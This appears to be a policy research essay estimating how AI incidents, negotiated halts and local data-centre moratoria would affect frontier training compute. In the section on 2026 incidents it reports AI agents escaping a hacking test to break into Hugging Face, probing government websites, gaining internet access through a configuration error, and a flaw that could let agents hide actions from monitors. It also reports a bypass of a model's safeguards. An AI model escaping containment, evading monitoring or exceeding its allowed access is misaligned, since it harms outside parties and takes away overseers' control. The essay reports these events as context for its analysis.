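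A negotiated halt would start with a limit on compute. Suppose governments prohibited training runs above 10^26 operations, a fifth of the estimated compute used to train Grok 4. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second at 40% of its peak speed, so about 29,000 of them would take 100 days to reach the limit, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide. Governments would also have to decide whether the limit covered only pretraining or also reinforcement learning and inference.

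Next, each country would need to know where the others' chips were. Governments could declare their large data centres and let foreign inspectors count the chips, or require chips that report their own location. The Malaysian trade records suggest that these methods could miss about 80,000 chips, assuming the $3.2 billion of servers cost $40,000 per chip. If gathered in one place, 80,000 H100s could reach the 10^26 limit in about five weeks and match Grok 4's training run in about six months.

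Inspectors would then have to check what the declared chips were doing. Barnett and Scher discuss methods that reveal few of a data centre's secrets, such as measuring its power use and limiting the connections between its chips. With more access, inspectors could use software to classify each job as training or something else. If these checks raised suspicion, they could visit the data centre or go through its logs. Both sides would also have to agree in advance on how to respond to violations.

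A country's breakout time is how long it would need to complete a prohibited project after breaking the agreement. Inspection works only if other governments can detect the project and respond within that time. A country with a large stock of chips and a trained workforce might need only the weeks or months that the training run itself takes, while one that first had to build its own chip factories would need years.

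Better training methods would weaken any fixed limit. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three every year, the low end of the range Barnett has cited. After three years, a limit of 10^26 operations would allow a model as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^27 today. To hold ability constant, governments would have to lower the limit 27-fold. About 1,100 H100s could finish a run at the new limit in 100 days, compared with 29,000 at the old one, and far more buildings hold 1,100 chips.

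A halt might slow this progress, because researchers would have less compute for experiments and new ideas might become harder to find. Barnett and Scher also ask whether a halt could instead speed it up by giving researchers more reason to look for methods that need less compute. They suggest measures aimed at people as well as chips, and mention the programme that paid former Soviet scientists not to work on nuclear technology.

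There are other technical objections. Countries may keep AI chips in military sites that they will not open to foreigners. Developers may learn to spread a training run across many small sites, or to train on gaming hardware and inference chips. China could eventually make enough advanced chips at home to escape controls on today's supply chain. A halt on new training would also leave existing open-weight models available for anyone to modify, which takes much less compute than training them did.

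The political objection may be harder to answer. Barnett and Scher cite treaties on biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals as precedents, but concede that such technologies often had only modest short-term benefits, while AI will be extremely useful to armies and businesses before a halt begins. They want an agreement stronger than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left after a change of president. Some critics fear that central control of computing would give governments dangerous power over their citizens. Barnett and Scher accept that risk but consider it smaller under a treaty than in a race.

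They favour a halt and have reason to present it as achievable, so their long list of unsolved problems is good evidence that a halt is not ready to implement. A cruder halt would be easier. Two governments that only wanted to prevent record-breaking training runs for a year could start with the largest data centres and ignore small clusters, since better training methods would have little time to make the limit less effective.

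### A disaster at home or abroad

How a disaster affects world training compute depends on where it happens and how Washington and Beijing react. In the four cases below, "home" is the United States, whose labs hold the record for the largest training run, and "abroad" is China. World training compute is the size of the world's largest training run, set to 1 at the time of the disaster. The old trend is fivefold growth a year.

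**If the disaster happens in the United States and governments cooperate**, the US government could order its labs to stop large training runs and ask China to stay below an agreed limit. World training compute would then remain at 1, which is 20% of the old trend after one year and 0.8% after three. China would have some reason to accept, because a limit set at the American record would let Chinese labs keep increasing their training compute until they reached it, while American labs could not increase theirs.

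The size of training runs after a halt would depend on whether the agreement also covered chip production. If the world's stock of chips kept growing 2.5 times a year during a three-year halt, it would be about 16 times larger at the end. The first new run could then be 16 times the old record using the same share of the chips, or about an eighth of the size it would have reached on the old trend. If governments had also capped chip production, labs would resume from close to where they stopped.

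If an AI disaster happened in the United States while governments were racing to develop AI, American officials might ban the products they blamed but protect training, for fear that China would take the lead. World training compute would then stay near its trend as long as someone paid for it. Investors might stop paying, but a national project could replace their funding.

The United States might also stop its own labs without an agreement. Suppose the largest Chinese training run is a seventh the size of the American record. If Chinese runs grew at the trend rate of fivefold a year, China would pass that record after about 14 months. After three years, the world's largest run would be about 18 times the old record, or 14% of what the trend would have produced. If Chinese training compute grew only 2.5 times a year, in line with sales of new chips, China would take about two years to pass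 the record, and its largest run after three years would be only about 2% of the trend. Even a halt that let China take the lead would therefore slow the growth of world training compute considerably, provided that export controls kept China short of chips.

**Disaster abroad, governments cooperate.** If China stopped its labs after a disaster there, the size of the world's largest training run would keep growing, because American labs hold the record. World training compute would fall below trend only if the United States also accepted a limit, and with no deaths at home it would be under less pressure to do so. American companies could blame Chinese carelessness and argue that their own safeguards were better. If both countries agreed to a limit, the effect on compute would be the same as in a joint halt after an American disaster.

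**If the disaster happens abroad and governments race,** training in the United States would probably continue at its old pace, and Washington might tighten export controls on China. World training compute would stay at 100% of trend while the American lead grew. A longer lead would make a later pause in the United States less risky but would also give American officials a reason to think they were winning.

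| Case | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Joint halt, disaster at home or abroad | 1 (20% of trend) | 1 (0.8%) |
| Disaster at home, both countries keep training | 5 (100%) | 125 (100%) |
| Disaster at home, only the United States halts | 1 (20%) | 2 to 18 (2% to 14%) |
| Disaster abroad, only China halts | 5 (100%) | 125 (100%) |
| Disaster abroad, both countries keep training | 5 (100%) | 125 (100%) |

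Open-weight models make it harder to classify an AI disaster as domestic or foreign. Bogaart and colleagues report that in an offline test by Epoch AI's researchers, GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A criminal in Europe could download a model like this and use it to attack American hospitals, and each government could then blame someone else. The governments would most likely respond by restricting the publication of model weights, which would not affect frontier training in the United States or China.

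## What the AI incidents of 2026 stopped

In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems, the US government forced two leading models off the market, and two frontier labs interrupted their own training. None of these events caused deaths or very large losses, so none was an AI disaster, but they are a small-scale test of what people stop when an AI system causes trouble, and whether that includes training.

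### How often an incident stops a system

Most AI incidents do not interrupt the system involved. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms, and set aside 187 in which AI was only incidental. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or 80%, nothing interrupted the system. The other 241 break down as follows.

| What interrupted the system | Incidents |
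|---|---|
| The company's own decision | 76 |
| An order from an agency or government | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical cutoff | 32 |

Perez does not count a withdrawal that came after the harm was over, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that backlash fails four times out of five. For example, a shopping mall took its security robots off patrol within days after one ran into a small child in 2016. Perez counts this as no stop because the robot had carried on once its path was clear. The figures are also approximate. Two AI models classified every incident separately and agreed on what had stopped the system about 80% of the time. Perez then checked 24 of the harder cases on which they agreed and changed five.

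AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, were stopped in 32% of the incidents involving them, compared with 18% for simpler tools. A few of the stops affected testing as well as sales. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and California suspended the Chinese company Pony.ai's permit for driverless tests in 2021. Those tests took place on public roads, so they were as exposed to the public as field trials of genetically modified crops.

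In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched the 2,109 entries of another public catalogue, the AIAAIC Repository, and found 91 AI systems that organisations had abandoned altogether. Organisations had deployed 77 of these (85%) before abandoning them. About 5% were abandoned as proposals and another 5% as pilots. This seems to support the view that backlash stops deployment but not the earlier stages.

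But the catalogues would show a similar pattern whatever effect backlash had. A system usually has to be in use before it can harm anyone, and journalists seldom hear about projects that companies drop during development. If a lab quietly cancelled a training run because of a rival's accident, both catalogues would probably miss it.

Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who work on AI, who described 12 abandoned projects. Only one had reached deployment, and two ended while the developers were retraining the model. The other nine ended earlier, including an attempt to build a large language model to compete with commercial ones. The respondents were a small group of volunteers, so their answers can't establish how often projects are abandoned, but the catalogues may miss many such cases.

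Neither dataset covers the most relevant months. Perez used records up to May 2026, and Chappidi and Singh used records up to October 2025. Chappidi and Singh also left out any system that later returned, so they would have excluded the best-known product withdrawal of 2026.

### Two models off the market, and a third delayed

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released its strongest model in two versions. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both versions from everyone but kept selling its older models.

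The government acted because Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws. It trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the whole order on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days.

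In the same month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and complained about having to. The limits seem to have lasted about two weeks, judging by the Guardian reports of June 26 and July 9 that Perez cites. This time the government issued no order and relied on voluntary agreements with the company.

Both cases fit the continuation view, in which products stop but training continues. Neither of Anthropic's statements about the order mentions an interruption to training. The cases are weak evidence about the starvation view, because losing two models for 19 days reduces income very little.

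The order did affect work inside the lab in one way, because it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A government that wants only to restrict a product can therefore also restrict its use inside the lab, perhaps without much thought about research. How much this slowed Anthropic's work is unknown.

### OpenAI interrupts its own training

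In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking abilities, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the attack before it knew where the agents had come from.

OpenAI then paused several kinds of research, as it described on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the break-in, it suspended research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and checked each job before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. When it published the post, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it carried out smaller runs to test its safeguards.

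*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. The break-in was only one of the causes. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, meaning that it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets with little guidance (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Astra had played no part in the break-in, but OpenAI's own rules committed it to pausing development if a model reached that level.

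OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the incident had made them more urgent. The Astra result might have led to a pause even without any incident, but OpenAI may have taken the result more seriously because its agents had just attacked another company.

OpenAI halted training again in late September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) instead attributes the halt to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the halt, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted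 environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on October 1, about a week after announcing the halt.

The September halt also covered internal use of OpenAI's most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. On the continuation view, internal use and training are the most likely to survive a backlash. OpenAI stopped both, and none of these reports describes it withdrawing a product from sale.

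The likely reason is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test inside OpenAI's research systems, which the company had to make safer before it could carry on. Withdrawing ChatGPT would not have helped. Chernobyl, by contrast, was an accident at a working power station, and regulators could respond to it without closing university laboratories. An AI disaster that began with a released product might lead to something closer to the June order, with the product banned and training allowed to continue.

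The table lists these interruptions alongside the two product cases and the two pauses at Anthropic already described. The first of those pauses also followed incidents.

| What stopped | Who decided | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US government | 19 days for Fable 5, two weeks for some users of Mythos 5 |
| Full release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | About two weeks |
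| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models for release | OpenAI | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI | Still on hold on August 18, end unknown |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | OpenAI | About a week |
| Some of Anthropic's training | Anthropic | Several weeks |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Anthropic, with no incident as the trigger | At least six weeks |

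The government stopped only products, but some labs paused training after incidents. There is no public evidence that Google, Meta or SpaceXAI paused training, or that any lab permanently reduced the size of a planned run.

### How much training was lost

The known pauses were too short to show up in the compute trend. At fivefold growth a year, a two-week halt that a lab never makes up leaves its training compute at about 94% of what it would have been. OpenAI's largest planned run may have been delayed longer. If it was on hold from August 7 until October 1, and the lab made up none of that time, the figure would be about 78%. Both shortfalls are well within the factor-of-three uncertainty of even the best outside estimates.

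According to Liu (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company still expected to release new models soon and that the August pause would affect later ones. If he was right, the models released in the autumn do not indicate how much the pause set OpenAI back.

Those models were strong. When ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, came out in March, frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra, which shares its name with the model OpenAI had slowed down, scored 70.3% on the standard version, according to ARC Prize. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released the same month, scored 79%. The incidents did not stop progress in capability, but these scores don't measure training compute. Both labs may have done much of the training before the pauses or gained more from better methods than from larger runs.

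Outsiders also have to trust the labs' descriptions of their own pauses. Liu quotes readers who suspected that OpenAI's announcement was marketing, or an excuse for a failed training run. Investors were already disappointed that OpenAI's revenue had grown only 18% in the second quarter, while Anthropic was growing much faster. That gave OpenAI a reason to hide a failed run, but also made a real pause more expensive.

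METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several flaws. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. Their review concerned security and does not confirm how long any training run stopped.

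The new safeguards may tie up more compute than the pauses did. For models at least as capable as Sol, one of its 2026 models, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. Staff who receive a critical alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

If the 20% monitoring overhead that OpenAI estimates applied to an entire training run, a lab with a fixed number of chips could do only 83% as much training as before. That would equal a delay of about six weeks, though the actual loss would be smaller because only part of training consists of inference. A constant overhead would lower compute by the same proportion each year, so growth would slow only if the overhead kept rising.

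Labs may also become more cautious about large runs in general. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the Hugging Face break-in had started a broader change in how labs think about scaling up safely. One person's account is weak evidence, but the later pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are consistent with it.

### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

Government investigations came later and have moved more slowly. In October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

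California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state argues that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A subpoena or a lawsuit could lead to an order that stops something, but neither does so by itself.

Such an order could extend beyond products. Perez describes a 2021 case in which the FTC found that a photo company, Everalbum, had trained a face-recognition model on users' pictures without proper consent. The agency made the company delete both the model and the data used to train it. In 2024 an FTC settlement barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. A deletion order against a frontier lab could destroy a model that was very expensive to train and make investors more reluctant to fund another.

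Those cases concerned misuse of personal data and facial recognition, so they may be a weak precedent for an agent that escapes from a test. Deletion is also hard to verify, since anyone with access can copy a model quickly. The FTC relied on a sworn statement from the company. Regulators would have even fewer ways to notice a copy of a model that a lab uses only internally.

In Tan's model, private costs such as a damages award can slow a race. California's suit is an early test of whether courts will award damages. Even a large award might change how OpenAI tests its agents more than it shrinks the company's next training run.

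### Proposals to slow training itself

The incidents also led people inside the labs to propose limits on development. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By mid-September the letter had 1,293 signatories, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's Shane Legg.

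The letter asked for the ability to slow down, a weaker demand than an immediate slowdown. Amodei went further on September 12 by proposing to place outside evaluators inside labs and coordinate checks on what new models can do. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed the proposal the same day.

In November Amodei published a plan for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require frontier labs to assess their risks and accept outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. A lab with a much stronger new model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

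The wait could matter more than its length suggests, because a lab would face it again with every major new model. Suppose a lab trains one such model a year, each with five times the compute of the last, and each wait delays the next training run by its full length. Annual growth in training compute would fall from 5 times to about 4 times with a 60-day wait, and to about 3.6 times with a 90-day wait. After five years, training compute would be about a third of what the old trend would have produced with the 60-day wait, and about a fifth with the 90-day wait.

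The rule could do little more than that at this pace. It would restrict use of the new model, but staff could keep using older models to prepare the next run. If those preparations took longer than 90 days anyway, the rule might not delay training at all. Labs that released major models more often would face the wait more often, unless they could argue that each model was only slightly stronger than the last.

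David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that an industry shapes rules to serve itself, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. The charge is partly plausible, because a company with Anthropic's revenue can pay for assessments and evaluators that a new rival might not be able to afford. But a power to block the riskiest training would mainly affect the largest labs, including Anthropic. Whatever Amodei's motives, rules that only kept small companies out would do little to slow the world's largest training run, because small companies don't conduct it.

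The government does not currently claim a general power of this kind. Perez notes that the June executive order on advanced AI does not authorise mandatory licensing for developing new models. Perez examined 40 laws and other governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia, and only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping AI systems.

Trump has shown little interest in slowing the labs. After discussing AI safety with President Xi Jinping in September, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. He took this position after incidents that killed nobody. It would be harder to defend after a disaster with many American victims, but he could still make the same argument about China.

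### Stronger models that stay inside

On November 24 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models internal. Some insiders thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted to stop training.

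OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

If labs do keep their best models to themselves, the models used inside labs will be stronger than those used outside, much as in the continuation view. A ban after a disaster would remove only the weaker models from the market, and the labs would already have experience using models they could not sell.

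But the employees' reason for holding the models back is that the models are hard to control, which is also a danger inside the lab. The Hugging Face attack came from agents that OpenAI was testing internally. If a future disaster began the same way, banning a product would not address its cause, and officials would have a clear reason to look at training and internal use.

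## Local opposition to data centres as a limit on compute

Backlash can also limit training without any law about AI models. In 2026 hundreds of American local governments, and a few states, stopped approving new data centres. A shortage of data centres leaves a lab with fewer chips for both training and inference, whereas after a product ban the lab can move idle chips from inference to training.

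Most of the opposition comes from people who would live near a data centre or share a power grid with it. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) lists worries about electricity and water use, noise, emissions and the cost of new infrastructure. Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governorship in November, complained during her campaign that data centres were "guzzling up all our water, guzzling up all our electricity". These complaints apply whether a data centre is training a model or answering customers' requests.

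### More than 300 moratoria

*The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reports that American local governments had adopted more than 300 data-centre moratoria by the end of October. Its monthly figures come from a survey by Michael Bommarito, who found 8 new moratoria in June 2025 and 173 in June 2026.

Voters have been just as hostile. Greenwood cites the election website Ballotpedia, which found at least 50 local ballot measures on data centres in 2026. Voters had decided 47 of them by November 4, and all but one of the results, in Harwood, North Dakota, favoured tighter controls. These results may exaggerate national opposition because campaigners partly choose where to force a vote, but a Gallup survey in March found that 7 in 10 Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area.

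Other trackers give different totals because they count different things. The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* counts both bans and temporary pauses. Some counts also include moratoria that officials have only proposed, according to posts by the research firm SemiAnalysis that PulseAugur collected. PulseAugur gives a much lower figure, over 50, for temporary moratoria alone.

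Many moratoria also cover places where nobody has applied to build a data centre. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments from Alaska to Florida acting before developers propose specific projects. Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers" a week after the election, although nobody had applied to build one.

### Why few projects have been delayed

SemiAnalysis examined the affected projects individually. In September, it estimated that about 20 gigawatts (GW) of planned capacity was in areas with local restrictions, but that only 1.5 GW of it faced a delay (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, 2026). A month later, it estimated that 2.3 GW out of 21 GW, or 11%, faced a delay, across three projects (Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). Most of the other projects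 were exempt or would not need the blocked approval until after the moratorium expired. Neither estimate includes a statewide freeze on permits in Texas.

Construction is growing much faster than the delays. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, expect 50 GW of new capacity in 2027, with more than 24 GW already at an advanced stage of construction. Davis and Olson present the 50 GW as American, but SemiAnalysis describes it as a world total and expects about 38 GW in the United States. New York's pause on environmental permits for large data centres has delayed nearly 1 GW, about 2% of the world figure or 3% of the American one.

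SemiAnalysis sells its data to companies and investors in the industry, and not everyone accepts its forecasts. The investor Brad Gerstner guessed that only about 25 GW would open worldwide in 2027, but even then New York's delay would be only 4% of the total. SemiAnalysis has also disputed a claim that companies would delay or cancel half of the American capacity due in 2026. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, trace the claim to a Bloomberg story about Chinese electrical parts, so even if it were true, it would be weak evidence about backlash.

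The largest single delay is to Project Jupiter, a $165 billion development in New Mexico. Davis and Olson report that local opposition, permit problems and a lack of power have all held it up. Oracle, the cloud company involved, has taken steps to protect itself from the cost of the delays. It isn't clear how much sooner the project would open without the local opposition.

### States join in

A town can refuse a data centre only within its own limits, but a state can stop issuing permits everywhere at once.

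| State | What it stopped | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Environmental permits for large new data centres | Pause began in July |
| Texas | Grid approvals from August, air and stormwater permits from September 21 | Permits resumed by November 16; results of the grid audit due December 10 |
| Oregon | Use of state land, then also air and water-discharge permits | Runs until July 1, 2027 |
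| Georgia | Nothing yet | Governor-elect has promised a moratorium |

Texas matters most, since SemiAnalysis expects it to provide close to 30% of new American capacity in 2028. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, signed a generous tax break for data centres in 2015. In August 2026, as rural voters turned against the industry, he ordered an audit of the power and water use, tax incentives and effects on neighbours of every data centre seeking a grid connection. In September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres until officials finished their reviews.

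*Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that an automated system kept approving some construction permits after the freeze began, until two advocacy groups noticed. The agency then suspended 17 approvals and went back to paper applications. Abbott lost the election on November 3, and the agency was issuing permits again within two weeks, before the grid operator had published its findings. One of the first permits went to a 750-megawatt gas power plant for a SpaceX data centre.

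The permit freeze lasted about eight weeks, but Hinojosa has promised another. She takes office on January 19 and wants a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. The regular session ends on May 31, and bills passed in the spring would not usually take effect until September 1, so her moratorium could last between four and a half and seven and a half months unless she makes a deal with developers sooner. She has since told CNN that she does not hate data centres, only the way they take advantage of Texas.

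Georgia may also adopt a statewide moratorium on data centres. Lansing (2026), who supports the movement against them, reports in *We Won A Battle In The Data Center War* that Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms has promised to sign one. Lansing also cites a survey by a local nonprofit in which 83% of Georgians favoured a moratorium.

### Forecasts and bills since the midterms

Forecasters now see much more capacity at risk, though they define the risk differently. In *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, Thomas (2026) expects pauses in some of the largest markets, followed by new rules, but says the election did not end the boom. In *SOX plunges 12.2% as midterm backlash hits AI chip demand timing*, Sean (2026) reports that the bank UBS put about 30% of the capacity due to open in 2028 at risk of a pause.

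The largest estimate, from the analytics firm Orennia, is that 191 GW of planned capacity faces new risk, mainly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). That is almost as much as the 194 GW that BloombergNEF expects all American data centres to use in 2035, according to Latitude Media. But much of the 191 GW would probably never have opened anyway. Developers plan far more than they will build, partly because asking for a grid connection can be cheap. After Ohio regulators ordered large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, requests to one utility fell from over 30 GW to 13 GW (S&P Global, 2025).

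Most state bills so far would change the terms on which companies build data centres. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University counted more than 190 data-centre bills in the first eleven months of 2025, about nine times as many as in 2024, and more than two dozen became law. *Americans are increasingly opposing data centers* (Collins 2026) surveyed the states in June 2026 and found that state bills to restrict data centres were having trouble passing, while local efforts by towns and councils were succeeding. In Texas, 23 state senators, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee, now back a bill to repeal the sales tax exemption for data centres.

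Federal policy has instead favoured data centres. In October 2025 the Department of Energy proposed that the federal energy regulator override states to connect data centres to the grid faster. Capstone's *Data Centers’ Collision Course with the Ballot Box* describes the plan as legally and politically risky, because utilities and states are likely to resist it. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but President Donald Trump supports faster construction and could veto a national moratorium.

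Developers and their allies have also begun to argue in court that local moratoria are unconstitutional, as Heatmap's *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim* (2026) reported in August. If they win, towns may have to replace moratoria with ordinary planning rules, which could be just as strict but would take longer to write.

### How blocked buildings could bend the trend

Opposition today mostly affects compute that labs would have received two years from now. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, and developers need permits and a power supply before they can start. Barkin and colleagues find that companies have already started building about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in 2027 in the 20 leading states. They expect another 62.2 GW across the country in 2028, most of which companies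 have not started building.

A developer refused in one place can try another. Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* argues that blocked investment moves elsewhere instead of disappearing. Iceotope sells cooling equipment to data centres and so has an interest in reassuring its customers, but the small number of delayed projects supports its view. Moving still takes time, because a developer may have to wait for a new grid connection. If every refusal added six months to a project, the same data centres would open later, but compute would keep growing at its old rate.

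Data centre projects become harder to relocate as more places refuse them. A developer turned away by one Texas county can go to the next, but a state moratorium would force it to leave Texas, and a national one would force it abroad. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) finds that numerous jurisdictions abroad already have moratoria. American export controls could also limit which countries may receive the chips.

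SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2028 allows a rough estimate of the possible losses. Suppose Hinojosa's moratorium ran from January 19 to September 1, 2027, and delayed every Texas project due in 2028 by the same seven and a half months. If those projects would have opened evenly through the year, about 11.5 GW would move into 2029, or 18% of the American total. The second case in the table assumes that every state where a candidate for governor proposed a pause loses a full year's additions, about 30 GW in total. The third assumes that the whole country loses a year's additions.

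| Pause | Fall in US additions in 2028 | US compute at the end of 2028, compared with no pause | Equivalent delay in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, seven and a half months | 18% | 89% | About 4 weeks |
| Every state where a candidate proposed one | 48% | 71% | About 2.5 months |
| Whole country, one year | 100% | 40% | About 7 months |

The last column shows how long training compute, growing fivefold a year, would take to make up the shortfall. As in the embargo example, the estimates assume that chips less than a year old provide about 60% of the computing power in use. They also assume that labs use a constant share of their compute for training and that blocked chips are not installed elsewhere. The first two cases probably overstate the loss, since many projects already have their permits and some chips could go to other states.

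Even the national pause looks mild compared with a one-year halt in training, which sets compute back a full year. But a construction pause can become a lasting restriction, as happened with American reactors, and that would lower the growth rate of compute. New American capacity is due to rise by a factor of about 1.6 between 2027 and 2028, from 38 GW to 62 GW. If the total computing power of new chips grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, better chips must account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. If state laws held construction at its 2027 level every year, the compute that American data centres add each year would therefore grow by a factor of only about 1.5 a year, through better chips alone.

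Training might not slow as soon as construction does, because labs could protect their final training runs for a year or two by taking compute from customers and experiments. The first effects of a data centre shortage might then be higher prices and stricter usage limits.

Data centres may not be the tightest constraint on compute. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processor chips could become the main bottleneck in 2027 or 2028. If chipmakers cannot supply enough chips to fill all the new data centres, blocking a site would do little to reduce the industry's compute until sites become scarcer than chips.

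Opposition can also make building more expensive. Barkin and colleagues are not very worried about candidates who only want to impose conditions on data centres, because a developer can pay for a grid upgrade, redesign its cooling system and then carry on. Other evidence suggests that concessions do not always work. Iceotope reports that councils still reject plans that include water-saving cooling and noise limits. *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a Morgan Stanley analysis, which concluded that the big-money era for data centres was over.

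Investors seem to take the threat seriously. Sean reports that an index of American chip shares fell 12.2% on November 5, two days after the election, its worst day since March 2020. The fall may have had other causes, and a one-day drop in share prices does not itself reduce chip orders. But if investors came to believe that there would be no data centres to house new chips, chipmakers might expand more slowly, and the loss of compute would then outlast the moratoria.

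### What an AI disaster would add

The movement against data centres grew without a disaster. Local governments adopted the 173 moratoria of June 2026 before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the break-in did not cause them. The election results don't show how much fear of AI contributed to the opposition later. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question did not separate the two.

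There is a good case that an AI disaster would add little to the effect of local opposition. A town that has already banned data centres over its water supply cannot ban them again after a disaster. Opponents were already winning almost every local vote in 2026, yet most of the capacity in restricted areas was still on schedule, so a lack of public anger was evidently not what held them back. A disaster would not cancel permits that developers already hold or extend a moratorium in Boise to a project in Indiana.

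Local powers are also poorly suited to the problem, because councils mostly control land use and new construction and could do little about a model running on chips in a finished building. Turner Lee and West make the related argument in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that governments still need to hold the companies accountable. Even if every town in America refused to approve another data centre, a lab whose model had caused a disaster could keep training in its existing ones and in those due to open over the following year.

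On the other hand, a disaster could make opponents less willing to compromise. Developers can answer a complaint about electricity bills by paying more for power, and 11 of the 20 candidates for governor whom Barkin and colleagues tracked wanted conditions of this kind instead of a pause. Someone who thinks the models themselves are dangerous has little reason to drop their objection in return for a lower bill. Hinojosa's remark to CNN leaves open a deal with developers, but she might find one much harder to defend after an AI system had killed Texans.

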